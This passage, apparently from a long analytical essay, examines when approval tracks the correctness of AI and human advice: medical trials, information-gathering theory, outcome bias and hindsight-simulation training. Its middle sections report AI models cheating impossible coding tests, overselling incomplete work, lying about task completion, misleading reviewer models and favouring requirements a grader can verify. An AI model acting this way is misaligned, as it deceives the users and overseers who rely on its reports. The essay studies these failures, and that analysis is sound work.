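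Doctors chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they had advice, compared with 8.0% when they had none. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so their protection did not come from recognising and refusing bad recommendations. Knowing that a doctor had adopted the AI's plan would therefore reveal little about whether it was good.

The difference appeared in how often doctors chose a treatment close to the recommended one. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid by amount of fluid and use of vasopressors, and called two treatments adjacent if they matched on one and differed by a single step on the other. When the advice was good, the share of doctors choosing an adjacent treatment fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. When it was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. The rise was not significant on its own (p = 0.09),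 but the two changes clearly differed. Doctors tended to keep the recommended fluids and change the vasopressors. This worked well in the cases with poor advice, where adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

That last result also limits how far the finding extends. If the best treatment was often one step away from the AI's poor recommendation, moving partway towards that recommendation was a good policy. The same habit would have hurt patients if the recommendation had been on the wrong side of the grid. With only six cases, the benefit depends heavily on where the best treatments lay. A board deciding between release and delay may have no intermediate option, although it could sometimes find one, such as releasing to a limited number of users.

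Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made doctors reconsider the case. Only seven of the 158 participants who commented wrote that the AI had made them think harder, but five of the seven were in the group with a single recommendation, and the comments fit the pattern in the choices. One participant felt as if somebody were watching and judging the decision. The researchers had expected several options to encourage independent thought, but showing them seems to have distracted doctors. They moved towards the listed options whether the advice was good or poor, and some found it frustrating to see opposing treatments with similar estimates. Warnings also led doctors to avoid some of the best treatments. When the list of options to avoid was poor, the share choosing a treatment on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

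The doctors may have coped better than the BCG consultants for several reasons. They were specialists deciding a familiar kind of case, while the consultants were analysing an unfamiliar company. The sepsis system was also trained on patient records rather than people's ratings. It gave doctors a treatment plan without a written justification, so they could reject half of it without having to rebut a well-written argument. An experiment that gave doctors the same poor recommendations with and without persuasive explanations could separate these causes.

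Professionals also risk relying too little on good advice. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues as an example of doctors underusing accurate advice from a language model. A professional who learns to distrust all AI advice would avoid the consultants' mistake but underuse accurate advice, as those doctors did.

### When advice stops people from looking further

The theoretical paper *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that advice can also lower the quality of decisions when people know exactly how reliable it is and respond perfectly rationally. This can happen because good advice may make it not worthwhile for them to find out more.

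Suppose a correct decision about a release is worth $1 million more to a company than a wrong one, and the board considers release and delay equally likely to be correct. An audit that would settle the question costs $200,000. Guessing is worth $500,000 on average and the audit is worth $800,000 after its cost, so the board pays for the audit and always decides correctly. Now it gets an AI adviser that is right 85% of the time. Following the AI is worth $850,000 on average, more than the audit, so the board cancels the audit and is right 85% of the time instead of 100%.

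An AI that was right only 75% of the time would have done no harm, because the board would still have paid for the audit. The board's decisions are always correct while the AI's accuracy is below 80%. At 80%, the board skips the audit and its decisions are right only 80% of the time, improving from there as the AI does.

The board gains $50,000 on average, so it has not made a mistake. The losers are the people who would suffer from a bad release but don't pay for audits. Chen and colleagues likewise measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting anything for the effort of gathering information, partly because outsiders usually cannot observe it.

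Their model differs from this case in assuming that the cost of information depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so a board that is already 85% sure would pay less for a full answer than one that is 50% sure. Under this assumption, they prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, but it can when there are three or more.

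Their proof uses a function G, which gives the expected quality of the final decision for someone who starts from a certain belief, gathers as much information as is worthwhile, and then acts. Advice replaces the starting belief with one of several new ones, so

effect of the advice = average of G over the new beliefs − G at the original belief.

The new beliefs must average out to the original one. If G is convex, meaning that it never lies above a straight line drawn between two of its points, spreading the beliefs out cannot reduce its average, so no advice can do harm. Otherwise, there is at least one starting belief from which some advice makes decisions worse.

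In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition is uncertain. Suppose an AI system flags a fifth of these patients, including every severe case. Among the flagged patients, half are severe, 40% would be harmed by treatment and 10% are low-risk. Among the rest, 65% would be harmed and 35% are low-risk. The first three columns of the table below come from the example, and the last two follow from its assumptions once this AI is added.

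| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 5% |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 97% |

The average benefit per patient falls from 0.36 to 0.29, although the AI never gives false information and the severe patients do better. Without the AI, the possibility of severe illness makes careful tests worthwhile for everyone, and those tests also find many low-risk patients who would gain a little from treatment. Once the AI has ruled out severe illness, the remaining benefit is too small to justify the tests, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of the unflagged patients. Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown". With four possibilities, they find a second kind of failure, in which people keep investigating but shift their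 attention from a high-stakes distinction to a lower-stakes one.

They show that whenever harmful advice of this kind exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. A developer who tested an early version of an AI adviser might therefore wrongly conclude that a later version would also harm decisions. Conversely, a company could find that a weak adviser does no harm because its staff still check everything, then install a more informative one and see its decisions get worse.

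This mathematical result shows what can happen, not how often it does. People do sometimes behave as it predicts. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, participants with a confident adviser were less likely to pay for feedback on the adviser's accuracy. The doctors who said the AI made them think harder behaved in the opposite way, perhaps because its recommendation conflicted with their first impression. Advice that agrees with what a board already believes, as memo B did, seems more likely to end the board's inquiry.

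Persuasiveness makes this worse because people decide whether to investigate based on how reliable the advice seems. Suppose the board believes its AI is right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. It cancels the audit as before, but following the AI is now worth $600,000 instead of the $800,000 it could have had, so the board loses as well as the public. Without the audit, the board also has no result that would reveal the AI's real accuracy.

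## Does the problem grow as answers become harder to check?

In the model of sixteen memos, a board that can check less responds more to persuasiveness. Evaluators also miss more mistakes when checking is harder, almost by definition. A stronger claim, which needs evidence, is that poor checking helps convincing advisers more than others, so that approval favours them most on the questions where it is the weakest guide to correctness. Testing this requires comparing easier and harder checking, and researchers' comparisons differ in what they hold constant.

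### The same research ideas, before and after anyone tried them

The most informative comparison comes from AI research. In an earlier study, experts rated proposals for new ways of prompting language models, and they rated those written by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than those written by human researchers. But the experts could judge only how promising each proposal seemed. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

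| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, proposal → paper | AI ideas, proposal → paper | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures. Effectiveness is the measure closest to a factual result. On the form for finished papers, a 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, and a 3 meant the new method did about as well as the old ones. Experts had expected a 6 from the AI ideas, but the finished papers scored about a 4. The papers based on human ideas scored almost what experts had expected.

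The change in ranking is less certain than the fall in scores. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but none of these leads is statistically significant when each idea's reviews are averaged into one score. When Si and colleagues counted every review separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

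Part of the fall came from the researchers replacing planned human evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money. They did this for six AI proposals and none of the human-written ones. A reviewer had praised one of the six for planning to consult native speakers of several languages. After the researchers used an AI judge instead, another reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. However, excluding all six proposals did not change the conclusions.

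A more general reason may be that reviewers of proposals often assumed the experiments would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. But reviewers could make the same assumption about human proposals, and those scores mostly changed little once the papers were finished. The study does not identify what about the AI proposals made experts too optimistic.

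Proposal scores mostly predicted paper scores poorly. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to produce papers rated less exciting, although a correlation across 24 ideas is imprecise.

The main strength of this design is that experts rate each idea as both a proposal and a paper, so the idea's difficulty is the same for both ratings. Difficulty may explain why some ideas failed, but not why experts had rated the proposals so highly. Researchers were randomly assigned ideas within their preferred topics, so the fall in ratings is also not just the drop expected when people pick the highest-rated options.

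The study has other limits. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, and the final scores are still opinions, though better informed ones. The researchers spent fewer hours on AI ideas than on human ones (94 against 113), but reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the idea. Also, nobody trained the AI system to please these reviewers, so the study shows that an advantage in approval can depend on weak checking, but not that training on approval creates that advantage.

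### Overselling on large projects

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research instead compared how the same models behaved on different tasks. In his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold incomplete work mainly when a task was large, difficult, unlike ordinary software engineering or hard for a program to check. Within a task, they were most likely to skip tricky parts whose absence was not immediately obvious.

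Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

The write-ups also misled other AI systems. Greenblatt used separate copies of the model as reviewers. When he told them to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions, they usually gave a reasonable picture of simple cases. In harder cases, a write-up sometimes convinced them that the first model had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Their ratings could be poorly correlated with real progress, partly because attempts that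 cheated accomplished less but looked better. If cheating were common enough, this would produce the negative correlation that makes approval worse than chance in the model of sixteen memos. Greenblatt gives no figures from which to estimate the correlation.

This is one researcher's experience, and he describes his usage as unusual. He often gives models very hard tasks and lets them work unsupervised for long periods, which he thinks makes these faults more common and more visible. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less but is less competent on loosely specified work. In many of his examples, he could not tell how much the model had misrepresented its work and how much it had been unable to do better.

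Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone, on tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for these ones. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, but he doubts that those reasons extend to faults that are harder to measure.

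### Tasks that no model can complete

Developers' own tests give firmer numbers, though not always for the same behaviour. For example, the rates quoted earlier for impossible coding tasks, 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, measure different things.

The 29% is the share of samples in which GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task. Apollo Research, an outside group, measured it, and OpenAI published the result in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer issues with a model. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for covert action, meaning that a model strategically misrepresents or conceals something important, so the 29% is an exception among its results.

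The 45% is the share of attempts in which a model tried to cheat the tests, whether or not it admitted this afterwards. An online summary, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, gives the same figure for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Instructions not to cheat reduced the rate to 25% for Opus 4.5, 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and apparently 12.5% for Opus 4.7. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each model had made 40 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 25% and 37.5% could easily be chance.

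Anthropic's later models seem more honest about their work. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, testers gave models the record of a programming session that had partly failed, for example because a requested feature was missing, and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but its figures show a drop of more than sevenfold. It describes this and related tests as "toy" evaluations and warns that they are much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, reports no new concerning alignment properties.

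Less encouragingly, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something users would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about one in every 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. METR's estimate of the longest software task Sol could complete half the time ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. If approval or test scores can be this misleading about software, they are unlikely to be more reliable for strategy.

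None of these figures, however, shows what happens as checking becomes harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite the 45% and the 29% as examples of faults that seem to get worse on harder tasks, but a task that is harder to do isn't necessarily harder to check. An impossible coding task, for example, is easy for the testers to check.

### Harder to check or harder to do?

Tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, and difficulty alone can make approved advice less reliable. Suppose a board approves 80% of correct memos and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the question. If 10% of memos on routine questions are wrong, then 4% of the approved ones are wrong. If 40% of memos on strategic questions are wrong, then 20% of the approved ones are wrong. Approved advice is five times as likely to be wrong on strategic questions, even though the advisers are no more persuasive and the board is just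 as good at spotting mistakes.

Hard-to-check tasks are likely to be harder to do as well, since neither an adviser nor a model has much chance to improve without reliable feedback. Bowkis and colleagues also expect more capable research agents to design more elaborate experiments, which will be harder for people to evaluate.

Counting known mistakes can also mislead in the opposite direction. People find a smaller share of the mistakes in work that is hard to check, so the least reliable work may have the fewest known mistakes. Greenblatt often thought a project was going well and learned only later that it was not. If he had never found out, those projects would have counted as successes.

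Some evidence suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. If a model admits as soon as someone asks that it has not made a change, the problem was not simply that it failed to understand what was missing. In a similar case, Greenblatt had a model merge several approaches to a problem, one of which had scored well by cheating. The model's description did not clearly flag the cheating, but the model identified it at once when asked. Direct questions are an imperfect test, though, because they may lead a model to notice something it had overlooked. Greenblatt also found that models sometimes took a request to look for problems as a hint that there was one.

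The system card for Opus 4.8 gives an example that is more direct. Anthropic searched 780 records of safety tests for signs of deliberate underperformance. In one, a version of the model without its usual safeguards had two requirements that it could not fully meet together. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that a failure there would certainly be marked wrong, whereas the other probably could not be "literally verified by the grader". The builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, who neglects the renovation to finish on time, responds to the same incentive. One record in 780 cannot show how often the model does this. Early in training, the model also speculated about graders that nobody had mentioned, but Anthropic did not see clear cases of such open speculation in the finished model.

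### Holding the task fixed

To separate difficulty from checkability, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only what evaluators can see. Sah, Moore and MacCoun did something close to this with human advisers. They found that people followed the accurate advisers when feedback was free and the confident ones when there was none. This is the pattern the claim predicts, although the advisers were fictional and the task was very simple.

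A version for AI advice could use business cases like the one about the clothing company, in which details of the case settle the right choice. A model would write memos on each case before and after training on human approval, with access to all the evidence both times. The researchers would then randomly assign evaluators to see either the memo alone, the memo and the evidence it cites, or all the evidence with ample time to examine it. The memos would be identical in all three conditions, so differences between conditions could not come from differences in how often the memos were wrong. The measure of interest would be

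D = share of correct memos approved − share of wrong memos approved.

D is 0 when approval carries no information about correctness, and 1 when it separates right from wrong perfectly. It should fall for every adviser as evaluators see less. Under the stronger claim, it should fall further for memos written after training. If D dropped from 0.60 to 0.40 for memos written before training and from 0.55 to 0.15 for those written after, weak checking would have favoured the trained model, with D falling by an extra 0.20. If D dropped by 0.20 for both, weak checking would have made approval less informative without favouring the trained model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers could limit it to cases that the model got right both before and after training, or wrong both before and after.

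This experiment would test evaluators, but weak checking may also change what a model learns. To test that, researchers could train copies of one model on the same cases, with reward models given different amounts of the evidence. The story experiments discussed earlier come close, but when the reward model did not have the story, the model in training was missing most of it too, so its questions were harder to answer as well as harder to check. In a cleaner test, the model in training would always have the full text, and only the reward model's access would vary.

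### How far the claim is established

Two experiments give the claim some direct support. Poor checking helped the AI-written proposals in one and the confident advisers in the other. Both compared only two or three levels of checking, too few to show a steady increase, and neither used a model trained to win its evaluators' approval. The observations of recent models also fit the claim, but difficulty alone could explain them too. It is reasonable to expect the problem to be worse for strategic advice, but nobody has measured how much worse.

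The improvement in Opus 4.8's summaries is the best reason for optimism. It suggests that developers can sharply reduce false reports, at least where they can build test cases with known failures. It is much harder to find out whether the improvement carries over to work without known failures. Greenblatt's prediction that overselling will persist on tasks where experts disagree is hard to test for a similar reason, because the experts may also disagree about whether the AI oversold its work.

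## Can advice be judged by how things turned out?

A board that can't tell which memo is right could wait and judge the advisers by results, though results are an imperfect test. Their advantage is that how well memo B reads has no effect on whether the new model harms anyone after release. But results depend on luck as well as advice, learning a result changes how people see the original decision, and the board sees the result of only the option it took.

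Outcome bias means giving a result more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. Results are often useful evidence. When a patient dies in surgery, an outsider may reasonably suspect that the surgeon knew the operation was too risky. To isolate the bias, researchers have to tell evaluators everything the decision maker knew, so that the result provides no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

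### An operation with a known risk

The five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students read this case twice, with other cases in between, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. The instructions reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

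| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician chooses one of two equally good tests, then operates | −0.07 | −1.30 |

Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The true effect may be larger, because many students remembered their first answer and repeated it. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average. So telling directors to disregard the result would probably not be enough.

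The students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the case mentioned. This could explain part of the effect, which was smaller when the patient made the decision. But it can't easily explain the results of the third experiment, which used simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So a board that could somehow learn how the other option would have gone might misuse that information too.

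The fifth experiment most closely resembles deciding whether to rehire an adviser. Another student drew cards on the participant's behalf, and a red card won each of them $20. The student could draw from an ordinary deck, which was half red, or from one with an unknown mix of red and black. In one version, the student tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a black card than after a red one, since a red card suggested that the unknown deck was good. But participants judged the student by the winnings. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again, and one became less willing. After two losses, three of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing, although the losing student had made the better decision.

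Larger samples have confirmed the basic effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) included the heart case in *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of survey answers from 2,058 Americans. Each person saw only one version of the case. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after the patient's death. About four weeks later, the same people's average ratings were 1.64 and 1.04.

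The versions differed in risk as well as in outcome. The successful operation had an 8% risk of death, according to the survey wording published in *Outcome bias*, while the fatal one had a 2% risk, so people gave the safer decision the lower rating. The gap of 0.78 points therefore reflects both outcome bias and the difference in risk. Since the lower risk should have raised the rating of the fatal operation, the bias is probably larger than the gap.

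### When the risk seems obvious afterwards

In these cases the evaluators knew the risk. A board has only an estimate, and learning the result can distort that estimate. Baron and Hershey describe Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments demonstrating this hindsight bias. He gave people a scenario, told them how it had ended, and asked what probability others would give that ending if they did not know it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities actually given by people who did not know the ending. Knowing the ending also affected which details people considered relevant.

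Outcome bias and hindsight bias can reinforce each other. If the release goes badly, the directors may believe that the danger was obvious from the start, and judge the decision more harshly than even that danger would justify. Memo A lists several unknowns, and the one that caused the trouble will stand out when they reread it. If the release goes well, the same list may look like needless worry.

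### Lucky goals

Football offers a test with professionals and real consequences. When a shot hits the goalpost, whether the ball goes in is mostly luck. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared players who scored off the post with players who hit it from a similar position and did not score. In The Conversation, they report more than 13,000 such shots, of which 10,679 stayed out.

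The two groups had performed about equally well on average. But those who scored got significantly more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019). Scoring helped most when the goal was critical to the result and when the player was not yet established.

Journalists also rated lucky players higher, which can't be explained by other reasons a manager might have had for picking the scorer, such as the player's improved confidence or the wishes of the fans. Managers watch their players train and have far more evidence about their skill than a board usually has about an adviser's, yet one bounce of the ball still had an effect. In Hong and Henrich's (2026) experiments for *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, people similarly attributed success and failure too strongly to skill or effort.

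### How much a result is worth

The opposite mistake would be to ignore results altogether. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator knows little else, or when the decision maker has a motive to hide what they knew. Both conditions often hold for advice. Bayes' rule gives the right weight for this evidence:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result with a good adviser / chance of it with a poor one).

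Suppose good advisers succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 60%, and a board thinks its adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. One success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.70/0.60, which raises the probability from 50% to only 54%. One failure instead would lower it to 43%. Ten successes in a row would raise it to 82%, but a good adviser has only a 3% chance of such a run. Seven successes and three failures, a typical record for a good adviser, would leave the probability at 55%.

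A statistician could ask how many independent decisions it would take to tell the two kinds of adviser apart. If the board accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a poor adviser for a good one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a good one, the number is approximately

n = ((1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6))² ≈ 140.

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. At two decisions a year, the board would need 70 years. Even this assumes the board knows how often a poor adviser succeeds. To compare two advisers whose success rates are both unknown, it would need about 280 decisions from each.

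The answer depends heavily on how much advisers' success rates differ. If good advisers succeeded 90% of the time, about 14 decisions would be enough to tell them from advisers who succeed 60% of the time. Records are also informative when someone answers hundreds of short questions, as many forecasters do. In the weight-guessing experiments described earlier, clients who learned the true weight after every photograph soon followed the accurate adviser, but feedback came within minutes and luck hardly mattered.

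Strategic decisions also tend not to be independent. If a consultancy advises five clients to expand just before a boom, its five successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Comparing many advisers adds another problem, because a poor adviser can have an impressive record by chance. Suppose sixteen consultancies are all poor, each with a 60% success rate, and each has made ten independent recommendations. There is a 53% chance that at least one of them has been right nine or ten times.

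Rare disasters are even harder to learn about. If an adviser's recommendations carry a 5% risk of disaster each time, the chance of ten uses without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a 1% risk, the chance is about 90%. A board that initially thought it equally likely to have either adviser would still have to give about a 40% probability to having the more dangerous one after ten uses without a disaster. To rule out a 5% risk with 95% confidence, it would need 59 uses without a disaster. If the risk really were 5%, the chance of at least one disaster in those 59 uses would be about 95%.

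### The two memos a year later

Suppose the directors follow memo B and release the model on schedule. Release was the right choice if the risk of a serious failure was 2%, and the wrong one if it was 10%, and the directors initially thought these equally likely. If the year passes without a failure, the probability that memo B was right rises from 50% to 52%. If there is a failure, it falls to 17%. A failure would be strong evidence, but the chance of one is only 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the directors learn almost nothing and will be tempted to conclude that they chose the right adviser.

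If the directors follow memo A instead, they may learn even less, because they will see the lost revenue but not any accident that the delay prevented. Further testing might reveal a dangerous fault and show that the delay was justified, but finding no fault would not prove that it was a mistake.

Paying advisers by results could therefore favour whoever wrote memo B. A consultancy that recommends accepting small risks of disaster visibly succeeds almost every time. One that recommends caution causes visible drawbacks, while nobody sees the disasters it prevents, so it might lose its contract long before the other firm's first disaster.

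Persuasion still matters once the outcome is known, because someone has to interpret it. If a criminal uses the released model, the directors must decide whether the release caused the harm, whether the adviser could have foreseen it, and whether the harm outweighs a year of revenue. Memo B's author will have an answer to each question. Some experts in Tetlock's study similarly defended their failed forecasts by explaining that they had almost been right.

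### Showing evaluators a simulated future

Developers who train models on approval can't wait a year for each rating, but they can show evaluators a plausible result. This is the idea behind *RLHS* (2025), or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, by Liang and colleagues, whose models also appeared in the shopping experiments described earlier. Its starting point is that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict where the advice will lead, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. The method replaces one average with another:

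foresight value = average benefit over the futures that the evaluator expects after hearing the advice,

hindsight value = average benefit over the futures that a separate simulation generates.

In training, a simulated customer talks to a chatbot and decides which product to buy, if any. A language model acting as a "world model" then generates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacks the required resolution. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome. A developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so that a persuasive but false claim about the television's resolution doesn't affect whether the simulated television has that resolution.

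The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and used the larger Llama-3.1-70B as both evaluator and world model. They then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. The chatbot had access to a table of product features that the customers could not see. Customers rated the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirement.

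| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True value was scored as −1 for a purchase without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. Customers of the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing, yet before they learned the result they were as satisfied as the other customers. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of their choices, while those of the second chatbot's customers did. Training on hindsight had therefore made immediate approval a better guide to correctness, which matters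 for users who will never learn the result.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a general test of trustworthiness, the score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.50 after hindsight training, and 0.43 after ordinary training. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, changed much less, from 0.685 to 0.667.

Hindsight removes the evaluator's need to predict the future but makes the result depend on the simulation. The researchers argue that errors in the world model do little harm to honesty, because a chatbot gains nothing by deceiving the customer about an outcome that its words can't influence. This seems right about deception, but the chatbot can still affect which action the customer takes. If the world model underestimates the danger of releasing AI systems, training will reward advice to release them, however honestly the chatbot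 gives it. In the shop, a table settled whether a television had the required resolution, but there is no such table for the consequences of a release, and the world model would have to predict them with much the same knowledge as the adviser.

The method may also inherit outcome bias from its evaluators, because each of them sees a result that depends partly on luck. Averaging over thousands of simulations removes much of the luck, but rare disasters may still get too little weight. Suppose evaluators compare a simulated release with a simulated delay and prefer whichever turned out better. The release does slightly better nine times out of ten and ends in disaster the tenth time. Evaluators therefore prefer it 90% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores it 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 9). A disaster a hundred times worse would not change this difference,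 because the comparisons record which result was better but not by how much. A developer could reduce the problem by showing evaluators a summary of a thousand simulated releases, a hundred of them disastrous, so that they judged the full range of results instead of a single one.

Another gap appears when the customer does nothing. In the human study, people who bought something learned whether it was suitable, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. If a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, their second rating could not have reflected it. A simulation could fill this gap because, unlike a real board, a computer can run both the delay and the release. The researchers acknowledge that long, complex chains of events would need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

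### Do AI judges share the bias?

An AI judge that assessed advice without regard to luck would be useful to a board reviewing old decisions, but there is little evidence on whether current models can do this. Toubia and colleagues gave language models each participant's detailed survey answers and had the models answer new questions as that person would. When asked about the heart operation, these "digital twins" all rated the physician's decision as correct or clearly correct, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the version where the operation succeeded and the version where the patient died.

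The mismatch in risk makes it hard to tell whether this shows an absence of outcome bias. A judge who ignored the result should have rated the operation with a 2% risk higher than the one with an 8% risk, or at least no lower. A judge with outcome bias would have favoured the successful operation. Equal ratings could mean that the two effects cancelled out, or that the models rated the physician favourably whatever the details. Toubia and colleagues suspect that the twins may trust medicine more than people do. Only 4% of the twins refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a 10% risk, compared with about 45% of the participants. The heart case may also have been in the models' training data, because researchers have used it since 1988. A better test would give an AI judge new cases with the same stated risk and vary only the result.

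People may also judge a machine's failures differently from a person's. In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They were partly reacting to errors that no forecaster can avoid when chance plays a part. The model gave only numbers, though, and an AI adviser that can apologise and fluently explain a failure might lose less trust, whether or not it deserves to.

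### Answering for the process or for the result

Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, people reanalyse it from the decision maker's point of view at the time. An organisation can go further and hold advisers accountable for how they reached their recommendations rather than for the results. This would keep careful advisers from being blamed for bad luck and careless ones from being credited for good luck.

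Experiments on the two kinds of accountability have had mixed results. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people make predictions from several pieces of information. On simple tasks, where each piece contributed separately, people held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for their results. This advantage disappeared when the meaning of one piece depended on another. Strategic questions often involve that kind of dependence, as in the clothing company case, where interview comments changed what the financial figures seemed to show.

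Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people in a long forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, and holding people accountable for both preserved some of each advantage.

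Forecasters in a tournament get many questions with clear answers, so they can learn from results and their supervisors can score them. A board that makes two large decisions a year can seldom learn from results or score its advisers this way, so it has to judge how the advice was produced. The directors must decide whether each memo's author analysed the question carefully, and most of their evidence is the author's own account.

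## What makes evaluators harder to sway, and how well does it work?

A board that has only the author's account of an analysis can ask someone else to challenge it. The board can also remove parts of the memo that impress readers without informing them, form its own view before reading, or pay advisers for stating their confidence honestly. All of these measures change how advice gets approved, but researchers have tested the first far more than the others.

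### Two advocates instead of one

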